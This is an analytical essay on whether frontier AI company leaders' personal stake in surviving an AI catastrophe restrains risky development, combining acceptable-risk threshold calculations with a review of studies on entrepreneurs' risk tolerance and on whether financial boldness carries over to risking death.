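# Risk-tolerant founders, winner-take-all rewards and the survival stake of frontier AI leaders

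## Why would a developer's own survival discourage recklessness, and what could weaken that?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI, and Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) cites both facts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* to rule out the simplest explanation for the companies' conduct, that their leaders do not know about the danger.

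A developer's *survival stake* is the personal interest in not dying in a catastrophe that the developer's own technology could cause. Most industrial hazards give their makers little or no such stake, because the makers can keep away from the danger. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, can live upwind of it. AI leaders have a stronger stake because an AI system that killed everyone would kill them too.

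### The argument from self-preservation

In August 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said that the institutions building AI would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. This was part of his reason for guessing, in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview by the small research group AI Impacts, that there was a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without extra effort from people already worried about the long-term future. The interviewers asked whether competition might override that care. Shah thought the usual comparison with nuclear weapons was misleading, since nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hurt the other side, whereas with AI, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too". Even if the United States and China each believed that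 the first to succeed would win everything, he expected them to take much less risk than in an ordinary race, because extinction is worse than losing. He also doubted that there was a point in the race at which anyone could declare victory.

In its strongest form, the argument is that money, fame and power are useful only to the living. A leader who thinks catastrophe is likely and builds anyway accepts a probable death for a fortune that probably nobody will be alive to spend. This deterrent doesn't depend on altruism or a regulator, and no insurer can take on the loss for the leader. In a story Häggström uses to make a point about ethics and consent, a taxi driver held up by a lifting bridge offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, and the driver should too, for selfish reasons, because the driver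 is also in the car.

A leader's fear of death can change a product only through the organisation that builds it. Shah now heads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that companies "do care" about safety but that outsiders should model them as apathetic. A product like Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, a change to one affects others, and the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

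### The acceptable risk threshold

How likely must death be before self-interest forbids going ahead? Let D be the value a leader places on dying in the catastrophe, S the value of not building the technology, and W the value of building it and winning. If the leader believes that catastrophe has probability p, going ahead is worth pD + (1 − p)W on average. That beats not building when

pD + (1 − p)W > S,

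which rearranges to

p < (W − S) / (W − D).

The right-hand side is the leader's *acceptable risk threshold*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the leader would still go ahead. The numerator is the value that winning adds to the life the leader would have had anyway, and the denominator is the difference in value between winning and dying.

Only the proportions matter, so we can set D to 0 and S to 100. If winning makes a leader's life 5% better, W is 105 and the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. If winning makes it 50% better, W is 150 and the threshold is 50/150, or about 33%.

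A rational person would therefore refuse a large risk of death for money but could accept a small one. For a leader to accept a 50% chance of death, W would have to be 200, a life twice as good as the present one, and it is hard to see what could provide that to someone who is already rich. For a 1% chance, W would only have to be a little above 101. People make similar trades whenever they take a better job with a more dangerous commute.

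Katja Grace based a rebuttal on this point in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one of her examples, a person must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call the project off, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling it off would badly damage the person's career. If it would end the career entirely, survival would have to be worth more than a hundred careers for stopping to be the better choice. The example also shows that S can include losses. Someone who doesn't build may lose a job, a reputation and a life's project, and everything that lowers S raises the threshold.

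The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this threshold a "Faust parameter" and sets his at 2%, because much else threatens humanity and AI might avert some of it. On the scale above, 2% corresponds to W of about 102. Häggström objects that such a number misleads when companies apply it to each release separately, because at 2% each time, humanity is more likely dead than alive after 35 releases. A leader who stays under the threshold at every decision can still end up with a total risk that they would have refused at the outset.

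### Taste for risk

Two people with the same prospects can have very different thresholds because they value gains differently. Economists describe this with a utility curve, which plots how much a person values each level of wealth. For most people the curve is concave, meaning it flattens as wealth grows because each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. This shape produces *risk aversion*. Suppose someone with $100,000 is offered a coin toss that will either double the money or halve it. The average result is $125,000, so a person who cared only about averages would accept. Someone with a logarithmic curve, for whom every doubling adds the same amount of value, is indifferent because the doubling and the halving cancel out. Someone with a more sharply bent curve values the toss at only $80,000 and keeps the $100,000.

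The standard measure of the curve's bend is γ. It is 0 for the person who cares only about averages, 1 for the logarithmic curve and 2 for the person who values the toss at $80,000. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can lift it past. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) used such curves to calculate the largest one-off extinction risk worth accepting for AI's potential benefits. His cutoff is the formula above with D set to 0. His baseline is growth of 2% a year and a life expectancy of 100 years.

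| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | The same, and life expectancy doubles to 200 | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The first column holds the technology and the prize fixed, and differences in taste alone lower the acceptable risk from about one in three to one in fifty. In the worked example, 10% growth is worth close to W = 150 to a person with a nearly logarithmic curve and close to W = 105 to a person with γ = 2. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar break at γ = 1, above which people tolerate very little extinction risk however much AI speeds up growth. This agreement adds some support, but not much, because both works rely on the same family of curves.

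Jones models a planner who, unlike a founder, weighs everyone's welfare equally, but one of his results applies to founders directly. The richer people are, the more a year of life is worth relative to what they spend, and the less they should want to gamble with it. Jones values a year of life for the average American at about six times annual consumption. With risk aversion of γ = 2, his formula gives 69 times for someone who consumes ten times as much. By this logic, billionaires should be among the people least willing to bet their lives on further growth. If some do so anyway, extra consumption may lose value unusually slowly for them, they may want something other than consumption, or they may think the risk is small.

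### The size of the prize

Power, a place in history, the belief that one is saving the world and a longer life could all raise W for a person who has no use for more money. In the table, doubling life expectancy moves the cutoff for γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%, far more than infinite consumption does, because the ceiling on utility does not limit the gain from extra years of life.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this idea much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, so launching the system would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be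 33%. Bostrom compares launching to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

This is awkward for the survival-stake argument, because a leader who expects to die of old age without AI, and hopes to escape death with it, has a selfish reason to hurry. But the 97% figure depends heavily on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the coming year. In Bostrom's own model, the best delay is longer when later years are discounted, and waiting is also best in many cases where it makes the launch safer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objects that people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end.

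That objection amounts to a lower D. If leaders regard everyone's death as much worse than their own death alone, and D is −100 instead of 0, the two thresholds in the worked example drop from 4.8% to 2.4% and from 33% to 20%. Delay raises the thresholds, so the survival stake deters most strongly those who expect the danger soon. Grace points out that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it. A leader with 40 years to live who expects any disaster to arrive in 30 would lose only the last ten. D is then about 75, and the threshold for W = 105 rises to almost 17%.

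### The probability a leader believes

The leader compares this threshold with the risk they believe they face, so underestimating the risk can undo the restraint even in someone with no appetite for danger. A leader with a threshold of 5% who puts the risk at 3% will go ahead, and will look like a gambler to a well-informed outsider who puts it at 20%. *Overconfidence*, believing one's own odds or judgement to be better than they are, is a different trait from *risk tolerance*, willingness to accept a gamble whose odds are known, but both lead to the same visible behaviour. Even a small difference in belief can change the decision. In a simpler version of Jones's model, a planner with a logarithmic curve runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, accepting a total extinction risk of one in three, but never switches it on if the yearly risk is 2%.

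Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), two of the companies' severest critics, think the danger fails to deter developers mostly because of what developers believe. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they respond to the objection that a technology this deadly would deter its own builders ("If everyone dies, they die too"). They argue that engineers have often harmed themselves with their own inventions, that AI researchers have grown used to odds no bridge engineer would tolerate, and that founders in every industry overrate their chances. They also suspect that some executives who talk about extinction do not believe in it the way people believe in traffic before crossing a road, though they present this as a guess. If they are right, the probability a leader quotes in an interview may not be the one that guides the leader's decisions.

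### Three ways the restraint could fail

A *selection effect* is a difference between a group and the wider population that arises from how members came to be in the group. Suppose a thousand people could found a frontier AI company, all of them put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and only thirty would accept a risk that high. The survival stake deters the other 970, and those thirty build the technology. Selection can also act on beliefs. If everyone had the same risk threshold, the builders would be those with the lowest estimates of the risk.

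A *convex payoff* is a reward that rises faster with success than it falls with failure, so more variable outcomes raise its average value. For example, a founder might keep whatever a company is worth above $100 million and owe nothing if it is worth less. A safe plan that leaves the company at exactly $100 million pays the founder nothing. A coin toss between $50 million and $150 million leaves the company's average value unchanged but pays the founder $25 million on average. Convexity concerns how the money depends on results, not how a person values it, so a sufficiently convex payoff can lead even a risk-averse person to gamble. But it limits only financial losses, so a founder's fear of dying might still discourage recklessness where ordinary financial caution fails.

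The doubt about the survival stake separates into three claims. The first is that people with high thresholds are more likely to start frontier AI companies and to rise within them. The second is that gambling is worth it for a leader because the rewards for winning are so large and the leader's own losses are so limited, with most of the harm from a catastrophe falling on others. The third is that even a cautious leader goes ahead, because holding back no longer secures S if a rival builds the technology anyway.

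Each of these explanations could be true without the others. Founders with an ordinary tolerance for risk might still face a prize large enough to make them accept the risk they perceive. Risk-tolerant people on fixed salaries might continue out of curiosity or conviction. A cautious leader with little to gain might race because stopping alone seemed useless.

The claim about people is the most disputed of the three. Häggström offers four explanations for why the companies continue: they think someone else will do it if they don't, they believe humanity needs their company to get there first, they have a "we can handle it" culture, and they face short-term commercial incentives. He does not list an unusual taste for danger. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and deny that especially reckless people set AI apart. They think the founders' optimism is normal for founders and only the consequences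 of failure are new.

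## Do entrepreneurs tolerate more risk than managers and other people?

The claim that bold people are more likely to start frontier AI companies applies an old belief about founders in general. In 1755 the economist Richard Cantillon described the entrepreneur as someone who bears risk by buying and selling at uncertain prices. About fifty years later Jean-Baptiste Say stressed the danger of losing one's capital and reputation. *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) traces the idea forward to Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where nobody can calculate them. Knight thought that entrepreneurs mainly bear uncertainty. Joseph Schumpeter disagreed with this tradition and held that the risk falls on the investor, according to *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs*, a research review by Kerr, Kerr and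 Xu (2017).

Richard Kihlstrom and Jean-Jacques Laffont turned the belief into a formal model in 1979. Everyone in the model has the same skills and chooses between a safe wage and running a firm with an uncertain profit. If too many people run firms, they compete for the few remaining workers, so wages rise and profits shrink until the more cautious founders would rather have a job. The least risk-averse people end up running the firms, and the rest work for them. This sorting by risk aversion alone depends on the assumption of identical skills, as Xu and Ruef (2004) point out in *The myth of the risk-tolerant entrepreneur*. If skills differ, a founder with an excellent idea may be more cautious than an employee with a poor one.

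### How poor the founder's gamble is

Selection of this kind should be strongest where the gamble is least attractive to a cautious person. Founding a company with venture capital, money that specialist investors put into young firms in return for shares, is a good candidate because an investor can spread money over fifty start-ups, whereas a founder has only one. A founder typically takes a below-market salary, plus a share of the company's value when it is sold or listed on a stock exchange. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, compared what such founders received over about 20 years with what they would have earned in a salaried job. They found that the founder's share paid $5.8 million on average, but almost three-quarters of founders got nothing from it and a few got more than a billion dollars.

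A simplified version of the gamble shows how misleading the average is. Suppose a founder has a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of $23.2 million, which also averages $5.8 million. Someone with savings of $200,000 and risk aversion of γ = 2 would give up this gamble for a certain $66,000, and a founder could easily lose that much by taking a reduced salary for a few years. With a logarithmic utility curve (γ = 1), the same person would want about $458,000. So would-be founders who differ in risk aversion should make very different choices, as the theory predicts. But wealth has a similar effect. Someone with γ = 2 who already had $2 million would want nearly $600,000 to give up the gamble.

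The review by Kerr and colleagues reports that, in the data, a person with risk aversion of γ = 2 and about $189,000 in assets would have been indifferent between founding a venture-backed company and taking a job. An earlier draft by Hall and Woodward put the break-even wealth at $700,000, so the exact figure is uncertain. Hall and Woodward concluded that start-ups attract people who are less risk-averse, have more money to begin with, prefer founding to employment, or are optimistic about their products, and only the first of these traits is risk tolerance.

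The gamble looks no better in recent data. In *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) found in new records of US venture capital deals that 84% of founders received nothing when they left their companies, while the top 2% captured 80% of the total value. These odds don't establish which of the four explanations applies to the people who accept them.

### Two meta-analyses with opposite results

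In *Risk Taking Propensity of Entrepreneurs*, an early and much-cited study, Brockhaus (1980) gave founders of new ventures and a group of managers a questionnaire of imaginary dilemmas. He found no evidence that the two groups differed in their willingness to take risks. Later studies got different results, often from small samples.

Stewart and Roth (2001) pooled 12 studies from 1980 to 1999 in a meta-analysis and found that entrepreneurs had a higher propensity for risk than managers. It was highest among founders who most wanted their companies to grow, and lower, though still above that of managers, among those who mainly wanted an income for their families. Miner and Raju (2004) replied with 14 studies that Stewart and Roth had left out, in which entrepreneurs avoided risk more than managers did.

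Much of the disagreement came from how researchers had measured risk-taking. Most of the studies in Stewart and Roth's pool used the Jackson Personality Inventory, in which people say whether statements about taking risks describe them. Most of those in Miner and Raju's pool used a test Miner had devised, in which people finish half-written sentences and a scorer looks for signs that they avoid risk. People who like to think of themselves as daring can tick the daring answers on the inventory. That is harder to do when completing sentences, but the result depends on how the scorer reads them.

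When Miner and Raju combined both sets of studies, entrepreneurs and managers were about equally tolerant of risk. Stewart and Roth reanalysed the combined evidence in 2004 and again found entrepreneurs more tolerant. The two sides disagreed about which studies measured risk-taking reliably and which samples really consisted of entrepreneurs. The difference between founders and managers is probably not large, because it did not hold up when the questionnaire changed. The gap between growth-seeking founders and the rest is more relevant to AI companies, but it comes from the self-descriptions that Miner and Raju distrusted.

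Xu and Ruef avoided the problem of small and arbitrary samples. They used a telephone survey of 64,622 Americans to compare 830 people who were starting a business with 431 who were not. Interviewers asked them to choose between three hypothetical ventures: a 20% chance of a $5 million profit, a 50% chance of $2 million, or an 80% chance of $1.25 million. Each is worth $1 million on average, so the choice depends only on taste for risk. The people starting businesses were more likely than the comparison group to choose the safer ventures. They were also more pessimistic about how many new firms would survive and how large they would grow.

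Xu and Ruef suggest that many people start businesses for independence and a sense of identity, not for money. A founder with such motives needs the firm to survive and has little reason to risk it for a huge profit. The stakes in the survey were hypothetical, and because most people who start a business never approach a venture capitalist, the finding is weak evidence about those who do. Still, it shows that someone can choose a risky occupation without liking financial risk.

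### Choices with real money

Koudstaal and colleagues wanted to find out why questionnaires and behavioural tests of risk tolerance produced different results. They gave both to 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands.

In the risk-aversion test, participants chose between a 50% chance of €300 and a certain payment that rose in ten steps from €25 to €250. The lower the certain payment they would accept, the more risk-averse they were. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would switch to the certain payment at €150. In the loss-aversion test, participants could accept or refuse a coin toss that would win them €6 or lose them between €1 and €10. Only 26 participants, drawn by lot, received real payouts, but nobody knew in advance who they would be. Participants also rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

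The table gives average scores, and higher scores mean more caution. The last two columns give the gap between groups divided by the whole sample's standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average.

| Measure | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees | Gap with managers | Gap with employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated risk aversion | 3.10 | 3.69 | 4.20 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
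| Risk aversion, real money | 5.03 | 5.17 | 5.78 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Loss aversion, real money | 4.77 | 5.08 | 5.29 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Entrepreneurs rated themselves clearly more willing to take risks than managers did. In the €300 gamble, the two groups behaved almost identically, and both took somewhat more risk than employees. Entrepreneurs differed from managers mainly in loss aversion. On average, a loss weighed 1.11 times as much as an equal gain for entrepreneurs, 1.18 times for managers and 1.23 times for employees. The three groups did not differ in their dislike of unknown odds once Koudstaal and colleagues allowed for age, education, income and experience. This result fits poorly with Knight's theory that entrepreneurs specialise in bearing uncertainty.

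Part of the explanation is that people mean several things by "risk". Self-ratings correlated with attitudes to losses and to unknown odds, as well as with risk aversion in the economist's sense. Their correlation with choices in the €300 gamble was only 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was even weaker among entrepreneurs. A founder's claim to be a risk-taker is therefore poor evidence of how they would choose.

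The result is limited because the stakes were low and most of the businesses were small. The largest possible loss was €10, and anyone drawn for payment was guaranteed at least €90 overall, so nobody could end up poorer. Among the entrepreneurs, 43% had at most one employee. When Koudstaal and colleagues looked only at the 446 whose firms were legally incorporated, a stricter test of who counts as an entrepreneur, these owners were also less risk-averse than managers when real money was at stake. Their risk aversion did not differ significantly from that of the 66 managers who were chief executives, though they were still less loss-averse. This hints that people who lead companies tolerate more risk than the managers below them, whether or not they founded the company.

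Holm, Opper and Nee (*Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty*, 2013) ran a comparable experiment in China's Yangzi delta. They drew 700 chief executives at random from business registers and 200 other residents, similar in age and sex, from household registers. Each executive's firm had at least ten employees and had survived for three years, and 78% of the executives had founded or co-founded their firms. The largest lottery prize was 580 yuan, about a third of the typical resident's monthly income but 4% of the typical entrepreneur's.

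The groups did not differ in their willingness to bet on chance, whether or not they knew the odds. In the raw averages, the entrepreneurs were more cautious by about 0.3 standard deviations when one of the options was certain. This is surprising, because they could more easily afford to lose the sums involved.

They did differ over *strategic risk*, where the outcome depends on what other people do. In a general-knowledge quiz, participants could accept a fixed payment for each correct answer or compete against three others in a contest that paid the winner 50 yuan per answer and a loser 5 yuan. Entrepreneurs were more willing to compete, by about 0.37 standard deviations, but this raw difference was only weakly significant and the comparison group had just 50 people. With a single opponent there was no clear difference. Entrepreneurs were also slightly more willing to let a stranger, rather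 than a lottery, decide their payment, by about 0.16 standard deviations.

Contests attract people who enjoy competing, and Schumpeter thought entrepreneurs had "the will to conquer" for its own sake. Contests also attract people who expect to win, some of whom may be overconfident. Developing frontier AI is more like the quiz contest than a lottery, because each company's success depends on several rivals. Ordinary tests of risk aversion could therefore miss a trait that matters in this industry.

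### Founders, hired leaders and inventors

Frontier AI companies have their roots in technology start-ups. *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members* (Kerr, Kerr and Dalton, 2019) surveyed people closer to that setting than Dutch shopkeepers or Chinese manufacturers are. The 999 respondents came from four sites, three in Boston and Cambridge and one in St. Louis, run by CIC, a chain of shared workplaces that began next to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Start-ups based at CIC had raised more than $7 billion in venture capital. The respondents included about 185 founders, 135 chief executives and other leaders who had not founded their company, 118 employees who had filed patents, and 561 other employees.

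Respondents rated how much they enjoyed taking risks, first in general and then with money. For finishing the survey, they could take a $5 gift card or enter a draw for a $2,000 one. Each entry in the draw was worth $2 on average, so a person who cared only about the average payout would take the $5 card.

Founders scored 22 to 41% above ordinary employees on the three measures, compared with 13 to 24% for hired leaders and 5 to 16% for inventors. Founders who had started at least two ventures rated themselves bolder than first-time founders. The four groups ranked in the same order on every measure, so boasting probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the gap between founders and hired leaders was smallest in the draw, the only measure that required them to act. As in the Dutch experiment, founders differed from other leaders more in how they described themselves than in how they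 chose.

The draw is a crude test of risk tolerance, because most respondents preferred it, including 59% of those who rated their own risk tolerance at 7 or below, and a $5 gift card matters little to almost anyone. Respondents were also surveyed only once, so founding a company could have made them bolder, and founding a second could have added to the effect. Repeat founders may also simply be the people whose earlier gambles had not put them off.

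Kerr and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that leaders of companies with more than $250,000 in venture funding seemed more risk-tolerant. They warn against reading much into this, since the sample leaves out companies that fail. Still, it agrees with Stewart and Roth's result for growth-seeking founders and the Dutch result for incorporated firms. A survey of 1,526 German entrepreneurs, described in the 2017 review by Kerr and colleagues, found that people who founded a business to pursue an opportunity were more willing to take risks than those who did so for lack of other work, as were founders driven by creativity compared with other founders. All four comparisons suggest that ambitious founders differ more from the public in risk tolerance than the average business owner does, but none of them measures how founders of very large venture-backed companies make high-stakes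 choices.

### Does the taste for risk come first?

To separate selection from the effects of experience, researchers have to measure people before they start a business. Most of the studies of this kind that Kerr and colleagues review support selection. In a sample of more than 5,000 Stanford business graduates, those whose first job was in an industry with widely varying pay were more likely to become entrepreneurs later. In German survey data, less risk-averse people were more likely to leave a regular job for self-employment, though risk aversion did not predict which unemployed people became self-employed. An American study found that a person one standard deviation above the average in risk tolerance was 13% more likely to become self-employed. Its author noted that estimates that ignore errors in measuring risk tolerance understate its effect by about 90%.

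The largest study followed 400,000 Norwegian men who worked full-time in 1993 and 1994. Hans Hvide and Georgios Panos used share ownership, years before any firm was founded, as a sign of risk tolerance. They counted men as founders if they took a majority stake in a newly incorporated firm between 2000 and 2007. Shareholders were about 50% more likely to become founders, which is a substantial difference. But only 6,300 of the men, or 1.6%, founded a firm, and more than 97% of shareholders did not, so risk tolerance alone is a very weak predictor. Share ownership is also an imperfect sign of risk tolerance, because people with more money and financial knowledge are more likely to own shares and better placed to start a company.

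The shareholders' firms did worse, with about 25% lower sales and a 15% lower return on assets. Hvide and Panos had expected this, reasoning that a cautious person gives up a secure job only for a very good idea, whereas a bold one will do so for a mediocre idea. If so, founders who succeed could be less bold on average than founders as a whole, which would partly offset the tendency of bold people to start businesses. Other evidence on success is mixed. Of two meta-analyses in the review, one found a correlation of 0.10 between risk-taking and business success, which would account for about 1% of the variation in success between firms. The other found that risk-taking was correlated with the intention to start a business but not with how well the business did.

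### How large is the difference?

If scores within each group in the Dutch experiment follow a bell curve, the standard deviations imply that a randomly chosen entrepreneur would score as bolder than a randomly chosen manager about 59% of the time on self-description. In the tests with real money, the entrepreneur would be less loss-averse 53% of the time and less risk-averse 51% of the time. Against a random employee, the three figures are 67%, 56% and 58%. The groups overlap so much that knowing someone is an entrepreneur is little help in predicting how they would gamble.

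In the previous section's example of selection, only the most risk-tolerant 30 of a thousand potential founders went ahead. If risk tolerance followed a bell curve, those 30 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above everyone else. When measured with real money, the gap between ordinary entrepreneurs and employees is only 0.27 standard deviations. Risk tolerance evidently has much less influence on who starts a business than it does in the example, because money, skill, opportunity and the wish to be one's own boss matter too.

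The difference in loss aversion also has only a modest effect on the acceptable risk threshold. For the leader whose life would be 5% better after winning, the threshold is 4.1% if the loss of life counts 1.18 times as heavily as an equal gain, the average weight for Dutch managers. It is 4.3% with the entrepreneurs' weight of 1.11. These figures give a sense of scale, but they rest on the strong assumption that people treat death as they treat the loss of a few euros. The choices in the €300 gamble cannot be used with Jones's table of extinction risks in the same way. They imply a γ below 0.4 for all three groups, because people are much less cautious over a few hundred euros than over their whole livelihood.

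A small difference in averages can mean a larger one at the extremes. If the gap in self-reported risk tolerance is accurate and both groups follow bell curves, people three standard deviations bolder than the average manager are almost three times as common among entrepreneurs as among managers. If the gap measured with real money is accurate, they are only about 1.2 times as common. No experiment has tested this. The Dutch one could not have, because anyone who took the gamble at every step got the same score, whether they were fairly bold or reckless.

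Founders also differ from one another. *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, which covers 21,187 start-ups, reports that founders differ from the public on broad traits such as openness to experience, but that they fall into six personality types. It did not measure risk tolerance, but an average across all founders may not describe any of the six types well.

The few people who lead frontier AI companies are far from a random sample of entrepreneurs. They could be far bolder than the average founder, or quite cautious, regardless of how founders as a group compare with managers. The research makes it somewhat more likely that an ambitious, venture-backed founder has an unusual taste for financial risk, but judging whether a particular AI leader has one requires evidence about that person's own choices.

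## Does a taste for business risk extend to risking death?

The experiments on entrepreneurs measured people's willingness to gamble with money, and no one could lose more than a few euros. An AI leader who risks a catastrophe also risks dying. If people who are bold in business are no bolder than anyone else about their own lives, a selection effect that favours business risk-takers would weaken the survival stake much less. Economists often assume that each person has a single attitude to risk that applies to everything, but many psychologists doubt this.

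### Money and physical danger

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked students at Ohio State University how likely they were to do risky things such as co-signing a friend's car loan, bungee jumping or driving home after three drinks. Among the first 560 students, willingness to take financial risks correlated at 0.46 with willingness to take health and safety risks. In a later sample of 357, the researchers separated gambling from investing. Gambling correlated at 0.44 with health and safety risks, but investing correlated at only 0.04, which is almost no relationship.

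Founders probably see starting a company as more like investing than gambling. Weber and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers sharply distinguished gambling, where they could not affect the odds, from risks they could reduce through skill or information. That would make 0.04 the more relevant figure. But the students' median age was 18, so few of them can have had much investing experience.

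*Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) found a closer connection in a representative survey of 22,019 people in Germany. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, first in general and then in driving, finance, sport and leisure, health and their careers. Most of the correlations between these ratings were close to 0.5, and a single underlying dimension accounted for about 60% of the variation in the answers. The format may have exaggerated the agreement, because someone who tends to pick high numbers will do so on every question.

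The table shows what these correlations would mean if attitudes followed bell curves. The fourth column gives the chance that someone who is bolder than average in the first respect is also bolder than average about health, which would be 50% if the two were unrelated. The last column gives the average boldness about health of the thirty people, out of a thousand potential founders, who are boldest in the first respect. Those thirty average 2.3 standard deviations above the norm in that first respect.

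| Boldness about | Source | Correlation with boldness about health | Chance of also being bolder about health | The thirty founders' boldness about health, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | Weber and colleagues | 0.04 | 51% | 0.1 |
| Gambling | Weber and colleagues | 0.44 | 65% | 1.0 |
| Financial matters | Dohmen and colleagues | 0.46 | 65% | 1.1 |
| Career | Dohmen and colleagues | 0.53 | 68% | 1.2 |

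With a correlation of 0.46, people who are 2.3 standard deviations bolder than average with money would, on average, be about half that far above average in boldness about their health. About 12% of them would be more cautious than average about their health.

Real business owners are far less extreme than those thirty. In the German survey, self-employed people outside farming rated their willingness to take career risks about 1.45 points (0.54 standard deviations) higher than otherwise similar employees did. The gap for health risks was about 0.7 points (0.28 standard deviations), almost exactly what a correlation of 0.53 would predict. The gap for driving, which can also be fatal, was less than 0.2 points and could have been due to chance.

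The evidence from people's behaviour is also mixed. Willingness to take health risks predicted self-employment about as well as willingness to take financial risks did, which suggests that some willingness to take risks extends across areas of life. But willingness to take financial risks did not predict smoking. People one standard deviation more willing than average to take career risks were 2.5 percentage points more likely to smoke, while those one standard deviation more willing to take health risks were 6 points more likely.

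Dohmen and colleagues concluded that the question about risk in general was the best all-round predictor of risky behaviour. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, reached the opposite conclusion after asking 760 people how often they took various everyday risks. Once they allowed for other traits, neither general risk preference nor willingness to take career risks helped predict the answers. The best predictor was impulsivity, the tendency to act without forethought, followed by a taste for thrills and willingness to take health risks. Founding a company and spending years building AI is hardly impulsive, so the habits these surveys measure, such as smoking, may be a poor guide to how a founder would weigh a deliberate risk of death.

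Measurement error complicates the comparison, because noisy tests make related traits look unrelated. When Weber and colleagues retested some of their students after a month, the two sets of financial scores correlated at only 0.44. Renato Frey and colleagues tried to get round this problem in 2017 by giving 1,507 people 39 measures of risk-taking. The average correlations between measures were very low, between 0.03 and 0.20, according to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*. Yet using a statistical model, the researchers found a general factor behind the measures, similar to the general factor in intelligence tests. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor accounted for 61% of the variance the model explained. Seven separate factors, including one for health and another for finance, accounted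 for the rest.

A general taste for risk probably exists, but as only one of several influences on the risks people take. Learning that someone is bold in business should therefore raise our estimate of their physical boldness a little.

### Chief executives who fly

Other evidence comes from business leaders who have risked their own lives. For *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, Cain and McKeon (2016) searched the US register of pilots for the chief executives of large listed companies and found 179 with a pilot's certificate and 2,931 without one. About half of the pilots lacked the rating needed to fly in poor visibility, which suggests that they flew for pleasure rather than to get to meetings. Flying small aircraft privately caused 21.5 deaths per million hours, more than 30 times the rate for driving. Steven Appleton, the head of the chipmaker Micron, died piloting a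 small plane in 2012.

Cain and McKeon then compared the companies over the years 1992 to 2009:

- Share prices were more volatile under pilots. The standard deviation of annual returns was 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 38.8% across all the companies.
- Debt was higher by 2.5% of the company's assets. The median company had debts worth 22% of its assets.
- The odds of completing an acquisition in a given year were about a third higher. Acquisitions under other chief executives tended to go with calmer share prices, whereas those under pilots went with slightly more volatile ones.

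The difference in volatility remained after Cain and McKeon controlled for pay packages that reward volatility, so financial incentives don't fully explain it. It also appeared when they compared the same company under different chief executives. But boards may have chosen bolder leaders when they wanted bolder strategies, in which case the pilots would be carrying out the board's plan as well as following their own taste for risk.

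Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the results either. Being a pilot had a correlation of only 0.01 with holding on to stock options that have already risen a long way, a common sign of overconfidence. Investors reacted no worse to pilots' acquisitions than to non-pilots', and slightly better at companies with low share prices relative to their assets, though this last result was only weakly significant.

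The study is good evidence that physical and business boldness go together among people who run large companies. But it found that people who take physical risks also take business risks, whereas the argument about AI leaders is that people who take business risks also take physical ones. Only about 6% of the chief executives were pilots, and a boldly run company could easily have a leader who would never get into a small plane.

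The size of the risk matters as well. Someone who flies 50 hours a year, at 21.5 deaths per million hours, has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in a crash each year. A person who accepts that for a hobby they love might well refuse a 10% chance. A pilot can also stay on the ground in bad weather, and a crash doesn't kill the pilot's children at home. Nobody has tested whether people who fly small planes are more willing than others to risk everyone's death along with their own.

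### Tolerance, belief and values

A chief executive might fly planes because the danger doesn't bother them, because they think they are too skilled to crash, or because they value flying enough to accept the danger.

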